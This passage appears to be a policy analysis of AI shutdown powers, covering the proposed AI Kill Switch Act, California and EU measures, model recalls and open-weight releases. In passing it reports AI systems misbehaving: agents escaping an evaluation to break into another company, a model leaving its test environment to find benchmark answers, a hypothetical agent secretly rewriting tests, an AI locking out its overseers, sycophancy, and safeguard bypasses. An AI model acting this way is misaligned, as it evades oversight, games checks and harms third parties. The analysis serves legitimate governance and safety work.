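A technical drill should measure the time from the first warning sign until the last copy of the system stops. This includes the time taken to decide on a shutdown, which may be longer than the shutdown itself. The result should not be averaged across sites, because an average would hide the slowest one. An unannounced drill on a Sunday night would reveal more than one that staff had prepared for.

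Outside testers could check whether a shutdown is complete by planting harmless agents with known credentials and scheduled tasks, then counting how many of the credentials and tasks still work afterward. If all 300 planted tasks end, the 3/n rule gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 1% on the survival rate, but only for tasks like those planted. Credentials that an agent has created and hidden would be harder to find, so the testers should let some of the planted agents create their own, without telling the staff where they are.

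*Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) argues that organisations that use an AI model must have a plan for losing it. When a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024, some hospitals postponed operations. A hospital could practise for an AI shutdown by running one ward without AI for a shift, using the paper procedures it already keeps for computer failures. Switching to another company's model is a weaker plan if thousands of customers would switch at once, because that company may not have enough capacity.

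Stopping an AI agent can itself be dangerous for a utility. Feldgoise and colleagues compare AI kill switches to the emergency systems that halt refineries and chemical plants. Engineers design those plants with a safe state to return to, such as having valves closed. An agent that has moved half of a power company's control data to a new system may have no such state. A shutdown drill should identify tasks like this, so that operators can hand them to a person or undo them before they stop the agent.

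Finally, investigators should try to reconstruct what the agents did from the saved records. Repairs can destroy evidence, as when OpenAI's staff accidentally cleared the message board, and cutting the power can erase anything stored only in a computer's working memory. Operators can reduce these losses by continuously copying logs to a separate system that the agents can't alter. They can also save a copy of each machine's memory before turning it off, provided the delay doesn't give the agents time to do more damage.

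## Who may order a shutdown

No American statute plainly lets an official order an AI company to shut down a dangerous model. When the Commerce Department wanted to stop two Anthropic models in June 2026, it used export control law. Rozenshtein's argument about that episode, as summarised in Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), is that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal standard for using it.

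Other emergency powers suit the problem even less. The Communications Act lets the president close wire communication facilities, but only during a war or the threat of one. The Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary give utilities emergency orders to protect the grid. Neither clearly allows an official to disconnect a data centre because of what a program inside it is doing, so government lawyers would have to look for a legal basis while the program ran.

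Members of Congress and California's governor have proposed clearer powers, and the European Commission already has one. These powers differ mainly in whether they cover unreleased models and in what officials must show before acting.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to be able to stop their systems. It would also let the U.S. Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI publicly disclosed its role in the Hugging Face intrusion.

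The bill covers an AI system if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at current American cloud prices, so the threshold in operations rises as computing gets cheaper. If a chip rents for $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in practice, $100 million buys 50 million chip-hours, or about 7 × 10²⁵ operations. If the price halves, the threshold doubles to about 1.4 × 10²⁶, and a model that was just above the old threshold is no longer covered.

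A company is covered if it runs such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or programming interface, and, with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt. The secretary would have to update the definitions of covered companies and systems within 90 days of the bill becoming law, and then every year.

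Covered companies would need the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The secretary would also have to consider requiring milder steps when there is a credible risk of an incident, such as slowing the service, disabling one capability, or moving work that depends on the model to a backup or an earlier version. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, presents this graduated framework as something the bill would establish, but the bill would only require the secretary to consider it.

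Four kinds of event count as a covered incident:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million in economic damage;
- the system hiding a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- loss of control, meaning that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

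None of these counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". A company would have to report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it.

The secretary may issue an order after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that a covered incident has occurred. The order must be proportionate to the incident and can require up to a complete shutdown. The company must then preserve the model's weights and records, notify users where feasible, and confirm that it has complied. CISA must verify the company's compliance.

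A company that objects to the order has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but it must obey in the meantime. If the secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company also has 60 days to ask the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit to review the order.

Defying an order could bring a fine of up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day. Even the higher fine may be too low, because a company that earns more than $7.3 billion a year from a model (365 × $20 million) would lose more revenue by shutting it down than it would pay in fines. The secretary also has to hold a hearing before imposing a fine. In an emergency, the government would probably have to rely on the attorney general to ask a court to enforce the order, because a judge can impose heavier penalties for contempt.

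The bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before it lapses on 3 January. Its prospects may improve after that, because Democrats will control the House and Lieu will hold the party's fourth-highest post there. Saxena (2026) reports in *Incoming Caucus Chair Ted Lieu Readies AI Safety Bill, Pushes Kill Switch* that Lieu also plans to release a broader bill on AI safety, testing and disclosure before the end of the year.

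### Whether the bill covers the incidents behind it

The bill's text may not cover the Hugging Face intrusion or the government's "awkward" use of export law against Anthropic, although Lieu's office wrote that the bill addresses the problems caused by both incidents.

OpenAI said the intrusion happened during an internal evaluation of its models' hacking abilities, so it could argue that the agents were in structured testing and that no covered incident occurred. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that OpenAI no longer controlled the environment once its agents left it. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing" or limit it to controlled environments.

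The bill needs some exclusion, because otherwise a company would have to report every red-team exercise that made a model misbehave, which would discourage testing. Congress could limit the exclusion to events whose effects stay inside the test environment. The secretary probably couldn't make this change alone. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that CISA would determine which incidents the bill covers, but the bill's text provides for updating only the definitions of covered companies and systems.

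Another difficulty is that the bill may not cover the research model behind most of the intrusion. Broadband Breakfast reads the bill as covering only systems that a company offers to others, and OpenAI never offered this one. The bill could also be read more broadly, because it defines a covered system only by the cost of computing. Once a company qualifies through its products, its expensive internal models might count too. Congress would have to make this explicit for the bill to cover internal deployment reliably.

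In Anthropic's case, Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model had not resisted a shutdown or hidden anything from its monitors. Officials could perhaps argue that the model had acted against its developer's instructions in a high-stakes setting, but Anthropic could answer that the researchers' work was red-teaming. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation praised the bill for letting the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". Under the bill's text, however, a credible risk triggers only the graduated measures that the secretary might require of companies, and the government can issue an order only after an incident has occurred.

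A model can meet that condition without harming anyone, by hiding an action or pursuing an unintended goal. A coding agent that secretly rewrites a test so that its program passes might qualify, so the secretary could have grounds to act over a minor deception, though only in proportion to it. Yet the secretary might have no grounds to act against a model that readily helps users design a pathogen until someone uses that help to cause a disaster. Even then, the company could argue that the model had done what its operator intended.

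The revenue test could exclude new models because the company must have earned $500 million from "such technology" in the previous year. If this means all its covered systems together, OpenAI and Anthropic qualify easily. If it means only the model in question, GPT-6 Astra could not qualify before January 2027, because it went on sale in September 2026. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, went on sale in mid-November, so only about six weeks of its sales would count in 2027. Under either reading, a new company with a powerful model and no sales would be exempt unless the secretary changed the definition.

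The bill also excuses a violation that results from a "technical defect" if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This is reasonable for a late report or a faulty log. But the exception applies to the whole section, including emergency orders, so a company whose off switch failed when needed might have a month to repair it without penalty. Congress could fix this by excluding emergency orders from the exception and requiring regular tests of the switch.

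### California's proposals

California's legislature approved an earlier requirement in 2024 in SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Before training a covered model, a developer would have needed the ability to carry out a full shutdown, which meant stopping the training and every copy under the developer's control. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. The developer would also have had to write down the conditions under which it would order a shutdown.

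SB 1047 therefore applied much earlier than the AI Kill Switch Act would, but it gave no official the power to order a shutdown, so the attorney general would have had to ask a court for one. In the Hugging Face case, the duty to write down the conditions for a shutdown might have helped more than the duty to have a switch. OpenAI's staff could have stopped the evaluation after the alert of 27 June 2026, but they let it continue, and the agents began breaking into Hugging Face in July.

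Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous, and that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings. These are fair criticisms of a threshold based on training cost, but they are a reason to cover more models rather than to leave the largest without a shutdown requirement.

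California's next law, SB 53, required less. According to a California Assembly analysis, a draft of the bill required developers to disclose information about their ability to shut down a model, but did not require them to have that ability.

Newsom returned to the idea after the incidents of summer 2026. His Executive Order N-9-26, issued on 18 September, revived parts of the bill he had vetoed (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). It gave state agencies until 16 November to recommend emergency shutoff mechanisms (Mills, *California AI Kill Switch Order Sets Nov 16 Deadline*, 2026) and sped up work on two newly signed laws about AI auditors. *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026) names the four advisers on the order, including Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White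 House science office, and Gillian Hadfield, a professor who works on AI alignment and regulation.

The resulting report, published on 18 November, recommends that companies develop shutdown procedures, that someone verify them, and that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It also recommends independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, as the Governor of California announced. Companies might therefore have to prove before release that their shutdown procedures work, though it is unclear whether the state could order an emergency shutdown during training.

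The state would use its power when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, according to Lost Coast Outpost. This lets the company, which knows the system best, act first. But it could cause delay, because a company that has slowed its agents and is still investigating hasn't clearly refused. A law could set a deadline after which officials may treat an inadequate response as a refusal. California has no such law yet. Becerra has promised to put "real shutdown authority" into law, and legislators can introduce bills from 7 December.

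### The European Commission's powers

Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can already ask the provider of a general-purpose model to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act calls this a request, but the Commission can fine a provider that ignores it.

The European Commission can act under the EU AI Act before any incident has occurred. An alert from the Act's scientific panel can lead the Commission to evaluate a model. It can demand access to the model for this evaluation, including its source code. If the evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a risk to the whole Union, the Commission can require the provider to reduce that risk. It can also order the model withdrawn, for which the Act requires only that the measure be necessary and appropriate. Before requiring either measure, the Commission may hold a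 structured dialogue with the provider and make any commitments the provider offers binding.

This procedure is better suited to a danger that develops over weeks than to agents that are already breaking into other companies' computers. Providers normally get at least ten working days to respond before a measure takes effect, although the Commission can shorten or skip this step in urgent cases. The procedure also applies only to models on the European market. A provider could withdraw a model from Europe and continue to run it elsewhere, and a research model that never left an American laboratory would not be covered.

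| Measure | What officials must find | When it could first apply | Who decides | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | That a covered incident has occurred | After a company has products with enough revenue, possibly including its internal models | Secretary of Homeland Security | In committee |
| FRONTIER Act | An imminent catastrophic risk, reported by an auditor | During development | Secretary of Commerce | Introduced; under revision |
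| SB 1047 | Nothing, because it required an ability and created no power to order | Before training | The developer, or a court | Vetoed in 2024 |
| California's expert report | An emergency, and apparently a company's refusal to act | Unclear | State officials | Recommendation |
| EU AI Act | That withdrawal is necessary and appropriate | Once a model is on the EU market | European Commission | In force |

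The FRONTIER Act comes closest to what the Hugging Face incident required, because an order under it could cover an unreleased model before the worst harm occurred. However, the order would depend on an auditor paid by the developer to report the danger.

### How much proof to require

In the Lawfare article *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026), Klaassen and Frazier argue that lawmakers want kill switches but have left it "dangerously unclear" who uses them, what they shut off and when that is justified. This criticism applies even more to the newer proposals than to Lieu and Moran's bill, which at least lists its triggers. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* makes a similar criticism of California's term "emergency" and of the SAFE AI Act, which three members of Congress outlined on 19 November. That bill would let the government stop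 models that pose a "serious and immediate danger", but the outline does not explain what evidence would show such a danger.

The right amount of proof depends on what the order would do. Suppose p is the probability that a feared attack is real, H is the harm that a shutdown would prevent, and C is the harm that the shutdown itself would cause. An order then does more good than harm on average if

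p × H > C, or p > C / H

If stopping a model for a day costs its users $200 million and the attack would cost $10 billion, officials should act once the probability of the attack exceeds 2%. Disabling one function at a cost of $4 million would be justified above 0.04%. A single standard of proof for every order would block cheap precautions if it required near-certainty, or allow very costly mistakes if it accepted mere suspicion. A better law would require more evidence for more disruptive government orders. The AI Kill Switch Act mentions a credible risk only in connection with the milder measures that companies might have to prepare.

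Officials would rarely know p this precisely, and they have reasons to misjudge it. The public would blame them for an attack they failed to stop, while the losses from an unnecessary shutdown would be spread over many users. Officials could reduce this bias by agreeing in advance which observable signs would justify a shutdown, such as an agent using stolen credentials outside its test environment. That would also make their decisions easier to review.

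### Speed and appeal

AI agents can do damage within hours, so an order that waited for a full court hearing could come too late. This supports the bill's rule that an order stays in force while the company objects. The bill's weakness is that the secretary who issued the order also decides whether to reconsider it, and the order stands if the secretary does not respond within five days.

American aviation law uses the same periods but provides more protection. When the Federal Aviation Administration suspends a pilot's or airline's certificate with immediate effect, the holder has 48 hours to challenge the claim that there is an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, must decide within five days and can put the suspension on hold. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company that wanted an independent decision would have to ask the appeals court to urgently put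 the shutdown order on hold. A body like the Board for AI would need experts on call who could study the company's logs within days.

The bill also sets no end date for an order and no condition for lifting it. A federal restraining order issued without hearing the other side usually expires within 14 days. An AI order could expire after a similar period unless the government showed a judge that the danger remained. If the judge needed more time, the order could continue for a few more days, so that a dangerous model didn't return because a hearing ran late.

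Without such limits, a government could use the power against a company it dislikes. The president can fire the secretary, who would consult two other presidential appointees. The bill requires a report to Congress explaining the order, but it exempts the company's nonpublic information from disclosure laws, so the public might never see the evidence. In June, the administration lifted its restrictions on Anthropic's models and never explained why. A state power would carry the same risk, and Newsom, who promotes California's version, is widely expected to run for president.

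Supporters reply that the present situation is worse. Lieu's office points out that the Commerce Department used export law against Anthropic because no suitable law existed. A law with stated triggers and a right of appeal would leave an administration less discretion than improvised orders do, but only if officials could no longer use the older powers. The AI Kill Switch Act leaves those powers in place, so an administration that could not show a covered incident could still send an export control letter.

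### People who depend on the model

A shutdown order would also affect hospitals, banks and other users that had done nothing wrong. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) reported that the bill raised concerns about business continuity. The secretary must consider possible disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the rules for companies, but an individual order need only be proportionate to the "nature and immediacy" of the incident. The bill doesn't require the secretary to weigh the damage the shutdown itself would do.

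Only the company, not its users, can petition against an order, and it may have other priorities, such as protecting its reputation or its relationship with the government. The bill requires the company to notify users when it can, but only after it receives the order, so a hospital might not learn that it is losing a system until the system stops. Officials could prevent the worst disruptions by keeping a confidential list of essential users and exempting them for a few hours, provided those users were not part of the danger.

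Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, compares a kill switch to car brakes, which let people drive fast. He expects customers to trust developers who can stop their agents. This is plausible for a switch that stops one malfunctioning agent, but customers may be less pleased with one that lets the government turn off every copy of a model they depend on.

An opinion article in CyberScoop objects that compulsory controls could create new weaknesses throughout the digital infrastructure, and compares the bill to the Clipper chip. The comparison is imperfect because the bill leaves the switch with the company and gives the government no technical access. But a single internal command that can stop a model worldwide is a target for hackers and disgruntled employees. The article argues instead for mandatory red-teaming, stronger security requirements and clear liability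 rules, which would make an emergency less likely but would not help much during one.

The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens with an AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out the people in charge. The company could not carry out a government shutdown order in that situation. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* calls a legal kill switch without technical means "a declaration rather than a control". Both objections support requiring companies to test their switches and keep them out of the AI's reach. They are weaker arguments against a legal power to order shutdowns, since a company may be able to stop a system but unwilling to.

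### State and federal power

A state order could easily affect people far beyond the state, just as the June order about foreign users cut off Americans too. Sorting customers by state might be easier than by nationality, but a rogue agent could attack Californian companies from anywhere, so an order limited to Californian users might leave it running. To stop such an agent, California would probably have to order a company to shut it down everywhere. Users in other states would then lose the service because of officials they didn't elect.

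Many of the leading laboratories are based in California, so it has a better claim to regulate them than most other states. Still, a state could order a shutdown while the federal government wanted the model to keep running, for example to defend federal networks. Neither California's recommendations, as announced, nor the AI Kill Switch Act specifies whose decision would prevail. Congress could settle this by letting states act on their own for the first few hours and giving federal officials the final decision on national shutdowns.

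Lieu accepts that a good enough federal standard can replace state rules, but he wants it to be a minimum that states can exceed. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, published an outline that would keep state laws that are more protective, according to Broadband Breakfast, but the revised text had not appeared by the end of the month. A minimum works well for testing or reporting, because a company that meets the strictest rule complies with all of them. It works less well for emergency orders, because a company cannot obey both an order to stop a model and an order to keep it running.

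### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

People who depend on AI for defence also worry about a power to shut it down. Early in 2026, the Pentagon refused to accept Anthropic's limits on military use of Claude and threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry, to make the company supply its models without those limits. It then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label it had previously reserved for suppliers with ties to foreign adversaries.

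The government argued in court that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation if it believed the military had crossed the company's limits. Anthropic replied that it had no back door into the military's systems and could not reach a model running there.

On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld one of the designations by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In August, a court in California had ruled against a parallel designation, which it considered retaliation for the company's speech. The two courts applied different laws. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

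The Pentagon treated a supplier's influence over its models as a danger, but the Commerce Department relied on that influence in June, when it made Anthropic shut down two models. The AI Kill Switch Act would require every covered company to keep the ability to shut down its models, with no exception for copies that the military runs. Read literally, the act might require a company to maintain a shutdown switch inside classified networks, which the Pentagon would probably not accept.

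Congress could give the power to shut down a model to whoever runs that copy of it. The military would have to be able to stop the models on its own computers, and the developer would be responsible for stopping the ones it hosts. This would prevent a company from disabling a weapon system over a contract dispute. However, nobody outside the military could then stop a model that went wrong on military computers. The law would therefore also have to name someone independent of the unit using the model, such as a senior safety officer, who could order a shutdown.

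Other customers could similarly worry about governments. Under the June order, a European hospital could have lost access to Anthropic's newest models because of a decision in Washington that it had no right to contest. A company or government that cannot accept this risk might choose an open-weight model and run it on its own computers, where a foreign official could not easily have it switched off.

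State governments can also refuse to follow a federal judgement about a supplier. In March 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom directed California's chief information security officer to review federal designations of suppliers, so that the state would not have to follow federal purchasing decisions. Many observers saw the order as a response to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, according to Ropes & Gray's *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (2026).

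## Whether a released capability can be recalled

A company ordered to shut down a model can stop running it on its own computers, but that may not undo the release. By then customers may depend on the model, and a company that published the weights doesn't know who has them.

### Withdrawal and recall

People use "recall" loosely for three actions. A provider might stop a service that customers already use, stop supplying a product to new customers, or try to get back copies it has handed over. An emergency shutdown is a quick way to do the first.

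*Article 3* of the EU AI Act has only two terms for pulling back an AI system. Withdrawal is any measure meant to keep a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall is any measure meant to get a system that deployers already have returned, taken out of service or disabled. Cutting off a hosted system is therefore a recall, even though nothing is returned. Deleting weights from a download site is a withdrawal, but people who already downloaded them keep their copies.

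These definitions fit open-weight models badly. Article 3 defines recall only for AI systems, whereas the European Commission's power to request a recall covers the underlying models. The Act also doesn't count people who use AI privately as deployers, so a hobbyist's copy seems to fall outside the definition. Since a recall only has to aim at these results, a provider could arguably comply by asking everyone to delete their copies. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks recall among the most extreme measures the Commission can require, but it might achieve very little for open weights.

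Carmakers can do better because they know which cars have a fault and official registers show who owns them. American manufacturers must write to the owners and repair the fault for free. Even so, roughly a quarter to a third of recalled cars never come in for repair. Software has made some recalls easier, as in December 2023, when Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States by sending them an update. The provider of a hosted model can likewise update it without users having to do anything, but nobody keeps a register of people who hold open weights. A download site can count downloads but not the copies people make afterwards.

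### Rolling back GPT-4o

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company withdrew the update. By Sunday, staff could see there was a problem. Late that night they quickly reduced much of it by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, and about 24 hours later all users had it without having to do anything themselves.

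Few recalls will go as smoothly as this one. OpenAI controlled every copy of the model, had a working older version, and acted before people had got used to the new one. It still couldn't take back the advice the model had already given.

OpenAI released the update even though some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off. It had no specific test for flattery, its other tests looked good, and users in a small trial liked the model. The company later said that overriding the testers was the wrong decision. Easy recall may encourage such mistakes, because a company that can undo a release within a day has less reason to delay it over a tester's hunch.

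Retiring GPT-4o altogether was much harder. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Many users protested, including some who described GPT-4o as a friend, and the company restored it for paying subscribers within days. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT again in February 2026, despite further protests, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so that could still mean hundreds of thousands of people.

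Car owners usually want a fault repaired, but some GPT-4o users were attached to the same warmth that worried its critics. Businesses come to depend on a model for more practical reasons. A firm that has tested its software with one model must repeat the tests with a replacement, and its staff may have forgotten how to do the work without AI. These problems grow the longer a model stays on sale. The provider also has a reason to delay a recall, because it would anger its customers, while the people protected may be strangers. Announcing retirement dates early and keeping a tested replacement ready would make a recall less painful.

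Other developers may also have trained their own models on a hosted model's answers before its provider withdraws it. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of training its Kimi K3 model on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable. If Kratsios is right, switching off Fable would not remove what K3 learned from it.

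### Why nobody can recall open weights

Forkast reports that K3's published weights total 1.4 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard disk. Downloading them over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes a little over three hours. Whoever downloads them can then run the model on computers with no internet connection, where neither Moonshot nor any government can see what it does.

The developer also loses the ability to repair the model. Moonshot released K3's weights in late July 2026. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model drew scrutiny in August for escaping from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. Moonshot could train a better successor, but it could not change the copies that other people already had.

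Takedown requests can remove some copies of a released model. In February 2023, Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first LLaMA large language model. About a week later, somebody posted them on an online forum for anyone to download. Meta sent takedown requests to websites, but the files kept circulating.

Cloud companies could also refuse to run a banned model. Just holding K3's weights in memory takes at least 18 Nvidia H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each, so most people would have to rent the hardware. But renting 18 chips at $2 an hour each costs only $36 an hour, and a cloud company can't easily tell which model a customer is running. Takedowns and refusals would mostly stop casual users and law-abiding businesses. A criminal group could buy its own chips or rent them from a less careful company.

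Some researchers have tried to build safeguards into a model's weights. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues trained models whose safeguards survived hundreds of steps of fine-tuning intended to remove them (*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, 2024). Later that year, Qi, Wei and colleagues showed that modest changes to the fine-tuning could defeat such protections (*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*). Attackers have the advantage because the developer must choose its defence before publishing the weights, while attackers can keep trying new methods for as long as the model is useful.

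### Filtering the training data

A developer can instead try to keep the dangerous ability out of the model. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text relevant to biological weapons before training models from scratch. The models had little knowledge of the subject, resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on it, and did no worse on unrelated tasks. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, for example through a search tool.

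Moonshot tried filtering with Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3. The company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training text and from the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning, but kept general programming material. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes the company as aiming not to publish weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

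Moonshot measured the effect of the filtering with its own test of finding and exploiting software flaws. A version of K3.1 Pro trained without filtering solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version solved 81%, and the older K3 had solved 33.3%. Filtering doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3 (9.5 of 57.2 percentage points).

One likely reason is that hacking depends heavily on ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Knowledge of how to make a pathogen more dangerous is easier to separate from the rest of biology. Another reason may be that K3.1 Pro was built from K3, so it probably kept whatever K3 had already learned about hacking. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with much more computing spent on the later stages of training.

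The filtered model was still strong at hacking. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that it was the first open-weight model to match Anthropic's June model on three simulated networks, though neither model completed the hardest one. Filtering made K3.1 Pro somewhat less dangerous at release, but users can reverse it by fine-tuning the model on the kind of material that Moonshot removed, and Moonshot cannot stop them.

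### How long a restriction lasts

The lag between closed and open models limits how long a restriction on a hosted model is useful. For general ability, the lag is a few months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured each open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common index. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind at its release. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated a lag of about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

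Open models seem to be further behind in hacking. In July 2026, AISI estimated that they lagged by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025, and it still considers the July estimate broadly right. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months, which is based on GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

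Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026 to give defenders a head start. About five months later, GLM-5.3 could also build complete exploits without help, according to Anthropic's report *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). In the report's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but never worked on safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, but Anthropic's estimate of the lag agrees with AISI's.

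Five months is not long enough for most repairs at the present rate. By November, maintainers had fixed only about 4% of the flaws that Anthropic's public ledger listed as reported to them. A developer can gain some time by restricting a model as soon as training ends, since these lags start only when a closed model is released to the public. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

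### The value of being able to reverse a decision

Economists worked out in the 1970s how irreversibility should affect a decision. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered choices such as whether to log an ancient redwood forest. An owner who spares the forest this year can still log it next year, but logging it can't be undone. If the owner expects to learn more about what the forest is worth, sparing it has an extra value that a comparison of average gains leaves out. Claude Henry independently reached a similar result the same year in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, showing that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages choose the irreversible option too often.

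The same reasoning applies to releasing a model. Suppose a model is safe with probability 0.9 and harmful with probability 0.1. In each of two periods, a released model earns 10 if it is safe and loses 60 if it is harmful. Tests will show which it is by the end of the first period.

| Decision | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release for good | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 3 | 3 | 6 |
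| Hold, then release only if safe | 0 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 9 |
| Release, then recall fully if harmful | 3 | 9 | 12 |

Waiting one period is worth 9, even though the developer gives up a period of income. Releasing the model permanently now is worth 6 and never releasing it is worth 0, so a developer that compared only those two options would release it now.

Now suppose a recall prevents only a share r of the harm in the second period. The rest costs 0.1 × 60 × (1 − r) on average, so releasing with a partial recall is worth

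12 − 6(1 − r)

Early release is better than waiting only if r is more than one half. If recalls worked as well for models as they do for cars, r would be about 0.7 and an early release would be worth 10.2. For a hosted model r may be higher, unless dependence on the model stops the provider from acting. For open weights r is close to zero, and the release is worth 6, the same as with no recall plan.

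Waiting is worth 9 only if the developer learns something in the meantime. If only widespread use could reveal the harm, a developer that waited would know no more in the second period than in the first. Its delayed release would then be worth 3, half as much as releasing at once. Waiting also achieves less if a rival is about to publish equally capable weights, because the harm may happen anyway. In that case, the delay helps mainly if defenders use it to prepare.

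### The case for open release

Supporters of open weights value their permanence, because neither a provider nor a foreign government can take the model away. Mozilla gives examples of people who could not have rented what they needed from a large company. A broadcaster in New Zealand builds speech models for the Māori language under a licence that leaves the recordings with the communities that provided them. East African farmers use a model on their phones to diagnose diseased cassava plants without a signal. Open models also put pressure on prices. By Mozilla's comparison, the best open model was three points behind the closed leader on a general index and cost 60% as much.

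Outside researchers can study an open model's internals without the developer's permission, and AISI counts some kinds of safety research among the benefits of open weights. Moonshot argues that open models help more organisations find flaws in their own software, including older systems that get little attention. But developers rarely publish their training data, which limits this scrutiny. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases, and none came with the full description of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Outsiders therefore can't check exactly what Moonshot removed from K3.1 Pro.

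These benefits can be large enough to justify an irreversible release. In the example above, permanent release would beat waiting if openness raised the income from a safe model from 10 to more than about 13.3 per period. But the benefit needed grows with the possible loss. If a harmful model lost 600 per period instead of 60, a safe one would have to earn more than 133. The case for openness is strong for a cassava model and much weaker for a model that might help somebody start an epidemic. Several of Mozilla's examples are small or specialised models, which a gate for frontier models could exempt.

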